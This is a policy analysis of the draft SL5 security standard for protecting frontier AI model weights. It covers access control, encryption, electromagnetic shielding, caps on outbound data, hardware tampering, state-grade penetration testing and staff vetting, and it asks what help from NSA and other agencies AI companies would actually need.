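Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard gives a more specific picture of the help a company could use. It cites the government documents behind its requirements and identifies where a private company can't get the government's version. The table lists the most plausible routes, but for most of these protections, nobody has yet used them to help an AI company.

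| Protection | What is public | What is restricted or secret | Most promising route | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control on servers | SELinux's code and NIST's lists of controls | Nothing essential | Published code | None of the three |
| Layered encryption | Most capability packages and the standard for encryption modules | Classified risk assessments, and Type 1 encryptors reserved for government and its contractors | Published specifications | Classification |
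| Shielding against electromagnetic leaks | Rules for secure rooms and shielded racks, and a censored test standard | The censored passages and current knowledge of what spies can pick up | Published specifications | Classification |
| Devices that control data leaving an isolated network | General requirements | NSA's detailed requirements and list of approved devices | Published specifications, if NSA released more | Mission |
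| Detection of tampered hardware | NIST's supply-chain guidance | Some anti-tamper technology, and a trusted-chip program reserved for government contractors | Classified briefings for chipmakers | Classification |
| Testing by state-grade attackers | General testing methods | Secret flaws, tools and the experience of agency teams | Direct work with NSA | Mission and clearances |

### Access control and encryption

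A company can start on access control without asking anyone. SELinux can stop a hijacked program from reaching the files that hold the model weights. The SL5 draft adds "weight enclaves", isolated parts of the network that run only tested, digitally signed code and require two people to approve sensitive operations.

The larger gap is in the AI chips. SELinux can't stop an attacker who controls the kernel of the host, the computer that feeds the chips. Under the draft, a chip must be able to block the host from accessing its memory. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the host's main processor to do this, and that vendors don't claim their commercial designs resist physical attacks. Closing the gap will take years of engineering, but it doesn't obviously require a state secret.

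For links between sites, the draft uses the two-supplier rule from Commercial Solutions for Classified and requires each encryptor to be validated to Level 3 of a public US standard. It says NSA's Type 1 encryptors might be preferable if the government allowed their use, and leaves open whether commercial ones are good enough.

It also leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand a leading state, even with several encryptors in a row. NSA may well have an opinion, since it has assessed the risks of similar designs for government networks. But even a one-word answer can be hard to release, because a "no" would reveal to foreign governments that NSA knows of a way to defeat equipment they may also use.

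### Shielding against electromagnetic leaks

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio signals that vary with the data it is processing. A spy with a sensitive antenna nearby, or a connection to the same power line, may be able to reconstruct some of that data. Agencies call both this problem and the protections against it TEMPEST.

The draft requires shielded rooms with filtered power and no wireless devices. Machines that process the most sensitive models must also stand in shielded racks that meet an NSA specification. These racks reduce signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power, so the fraction that gets out is:

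10^(−100/10) = 10⁻¹⁰

That is one ten-billionth of the original power. Shielding probably matters more for encryption keys than for the weights. An antenna would pick up signals from many chips at once, and an attacker would have to recover hundreds of gigabytes to get the weights, while a typical key is only 32 bytes long.

Anyone can read the rack specification and the rules for building secure rooms. The public has only a redacted version of the 1992 standard for testing equipment, so an outside laboratory can't fully reproduce NSA's tests. A company can compensate by using more shielding than it may need. The draft says it is unclear whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. If NSA knows that less would do, telling companies could save them a great deal of money, but it would also reveal what NSA thinks spies can pick up.

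### Controlling what leaves an isolated network

An isolated network still has to send out answers and research results. Agencies control this traffic with "cross-domain" devices. A data diode lets data pass in only one direction. A guard checks each message against format and content rules and blocks any that break them. According to NIST text reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues, such high-assurance filtering is "generally not available in commercial off-the-shelf products". NSA sets requirements for the strongest guards because they connect national security systems, and it doesn't publish the details.

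Guards work best on messages with a fixed format, such as a ship's position. An AI company sends out free text and code, where a clever attacker can hide data. The draft therefore relies on a simpler device, a hardware cap on the speed of outgoing traffic. If the weights take up *S* bits and the link carries at most *r* bits a second, copying them out takes at least:

t = S / r

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) and the cap is one megabit (10⁶ bits) a second. A thief using the whole link would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to copy them. The same link could carry about 31,000 tokens of text a second at four bytes each, which is enough for a good deal of research. The thief could save time by compressing the weights, so the company still has to monitor the traffic. The cap also doesn't protect a valuable training method that fits on a few pages.

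A cap makes it very difficult to train one model at several sites. Two sites exchanging a terabyte of updates every day would need a link of about 93 megabits a second, and a thief could use that link to copy the weights in a day. The draft requires companies to move such large amounts of data on encrypted drives, and acknowledges that this may make training across distant sites infeasible.

An AI company may not need NSA's guards if it can work within a cap on outbound data. It could build such a cap without secret knowledge, and its engineers know better than NSA how much data their research has to send out.

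### Tampered hardware

Someone who alters a chip in the factory may be able to bypass every other protection. The draft requires AI chips to prove their identity with a key built in during manufacture and to reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. The chips must also detect physical tampering, and might respond by erasing their secrets. Companies are to test samples before accepting a delivery and inspect important parts, for example with X-rays.

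Public guidance covers the general procedures. But the Trusted Foundry program, through which the US government obtains chips from vetted suppliers, is closed to private companies unless they are working on a government contract. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, says the government has also declined to share some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. Nevo proposes that agencies license or release what they can and that the government pay for chipmakers to adopt it.

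The best precedent here is the firmware work that followed the Enduring Security Framework's secret briefing in 2010. A few companies design most of the world's AI chips, just as a few designed most office computers then. NSA could brief their engineers who hold security clearances and let them build the protection into ordinary products.

The agency would have to do this early, because a chipmaker can't add such features once the design has gone to the factory. It would also have to accept that foreign customers, including some it may want to spy on, would get the same protection.

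### Tests by state-grade attackers

Nevo proposes that NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and employees' logins. Nevo says commercial testers can't replicate some of these techniques. The June directive mentions only "joint AI red-team exercises", which could mean much less, because red-teaming in the AI industry often means trying to make a model misbehave rather than trying to break into the company that built it.

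Each time an agency uses a secret flaw in a test, it risks exposing the flaw, since a good security team records what happens on its network. The testers can avoid this by starting with the access the flaw would have given them, such as an administrator's login, and seeing how far they get. The developers of SE Android similarly let an exploit past each barrier to test the next. The company would learn which of its inner defences failed without NSA having to reveal how it might have got past the outer ones.

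Such a finding should also be easier to release than the intelligence in a classified briefing. If the testers reached the weights through a badly configured repair system, they can tell the company's engineers without revealing anything classified. Some engineers would still need clearances if the testers used classified tools.

Since Nevo wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and others have built models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which gives them another way to test their own systems. This should narrow the gap between commercial and state testers of software. Testing with these models won't show whether a spy could bribe a technician or replace a part during delivery.

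### Agency methods and large AI clusters

The rules for secure rooms come from government facilities where people with clearances read, discuss and store secrets. AI data centres are far larger. In 2025, Anthropic expected that training a single leading model would need about five gigawatts of power by 2027, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Every power cable and cooling pipe entering a shielded room needs treatment to keep signals from leaking out along it.

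Machines on this scale also break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or almost eight times a day. Many such faults require someone to replace a part. Under the SL5 draft, only people with the company's highest internal clearance may enter the protected area unescorted, and there must always be two of them. This is manageable in a small vault, but a large data centre would need many more vetted technicians or have to leave broken machines idle for longer.

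Researchers would have to work differently too. The draft bans interactive programming inside weight enclaves, so a researcher couldn't change a line of code and run it again a minute later. Experiments that don't need the weights can run elsewhere on the isolated network. But people who study a model's inner workings need the weights, and some of them are trying to make the models safer.

The draft's vetting system is modelled on the government's and includes a "Private SF-86", based on the form that clearance applicants fill in. But a company can't search intelligence files, and the draft leaves open how to screen non-citizens to the same standard. California and Illinois laws may also restrict how closely an employer can monitor its staff. The directive's offer of help with vetting could therefore be more useful to a company than another technical document. An agency could warn the company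 about an applicant without explaining why, though the applicant might then have no way to answer a false suspicion.

Government inspectors would also be useful, because under the draft the company's own security chief or site security manager approves its secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

Nevo would start with small government-backed sites that run finished models but don't train large new ones. These sites would suit agency methods better because they would need fewer researchers and their software would change less often. They could also house a model found after training to need exceptional protection. Full-scale facilities would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, much as it does with its national laboratories.

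### Missing secrets or unfinished work?

One view is that AI companies mostly need to implement protections that are already public. The SL5 draft gives this view some support, because it links to all 30 of its references, including several intelligence and NSA documents. Nevo also criticizes the companies' plans. In 2025 Google DeepMind intended to apply only SL2 to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for comparable models. A company at SL2 has years of ordinary security work to do before lack of access to NSA's secrets becomes its main problem.

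The list of references is weaker evidence than it looks, since a public standard could hardly cite secret documents. The draft also covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. On several important points, it leaves open how much protection is enough, a question that secret knowledge of attackers would help answer.

RAND expected that reaching SL5 would require the national security community's help, and Nevo's proposal describes what that help might involve. Only about four of the proposal's 15 recommendations depend mainly on skills or information that agencies hold: NSA's methods for auditing software, anti-tamper technology, state-grade testing and threat intelligence. Most of the others require money, research, construction or legal authority. These are good reasons for government involvement, but they don't show that companies need agencies' secrets to reach SL5.

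The execution view seems right up to SL4, which AI companies could probably reach with private money. At SL5, secret knowledge probably helps more with choosing defences and checking that they work than with building them. A company could install everything in the draft and still not know whether a leading state could get in. An attack by NSA's testers would give it much better evidence, although a failed attack would show only that those testers couldn't get in with the methods they used.

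Someone also has to make companies do the work. A second RAND report describes several ways to do this, including a government program that approves AI developers for federal use and an industry group that certifies its members. The government program would use federal purchasing much as Commercial Solutions for Classified does. Under RAND's least intrusive option, companies regulate themselves and the government provides intelligence and technical help.

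AI companies and their suppliers need different kinds of help at different times. Chipmakers need advice about tampering years before a secure data centre opens, so secrets about tampering are the most urgent to share. The SL5 Task Force hopes to propose joint research with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. State-grade testing of a complete SL5 site can wait until somebody has built one, but the NSA could test the companies' existing networks now.
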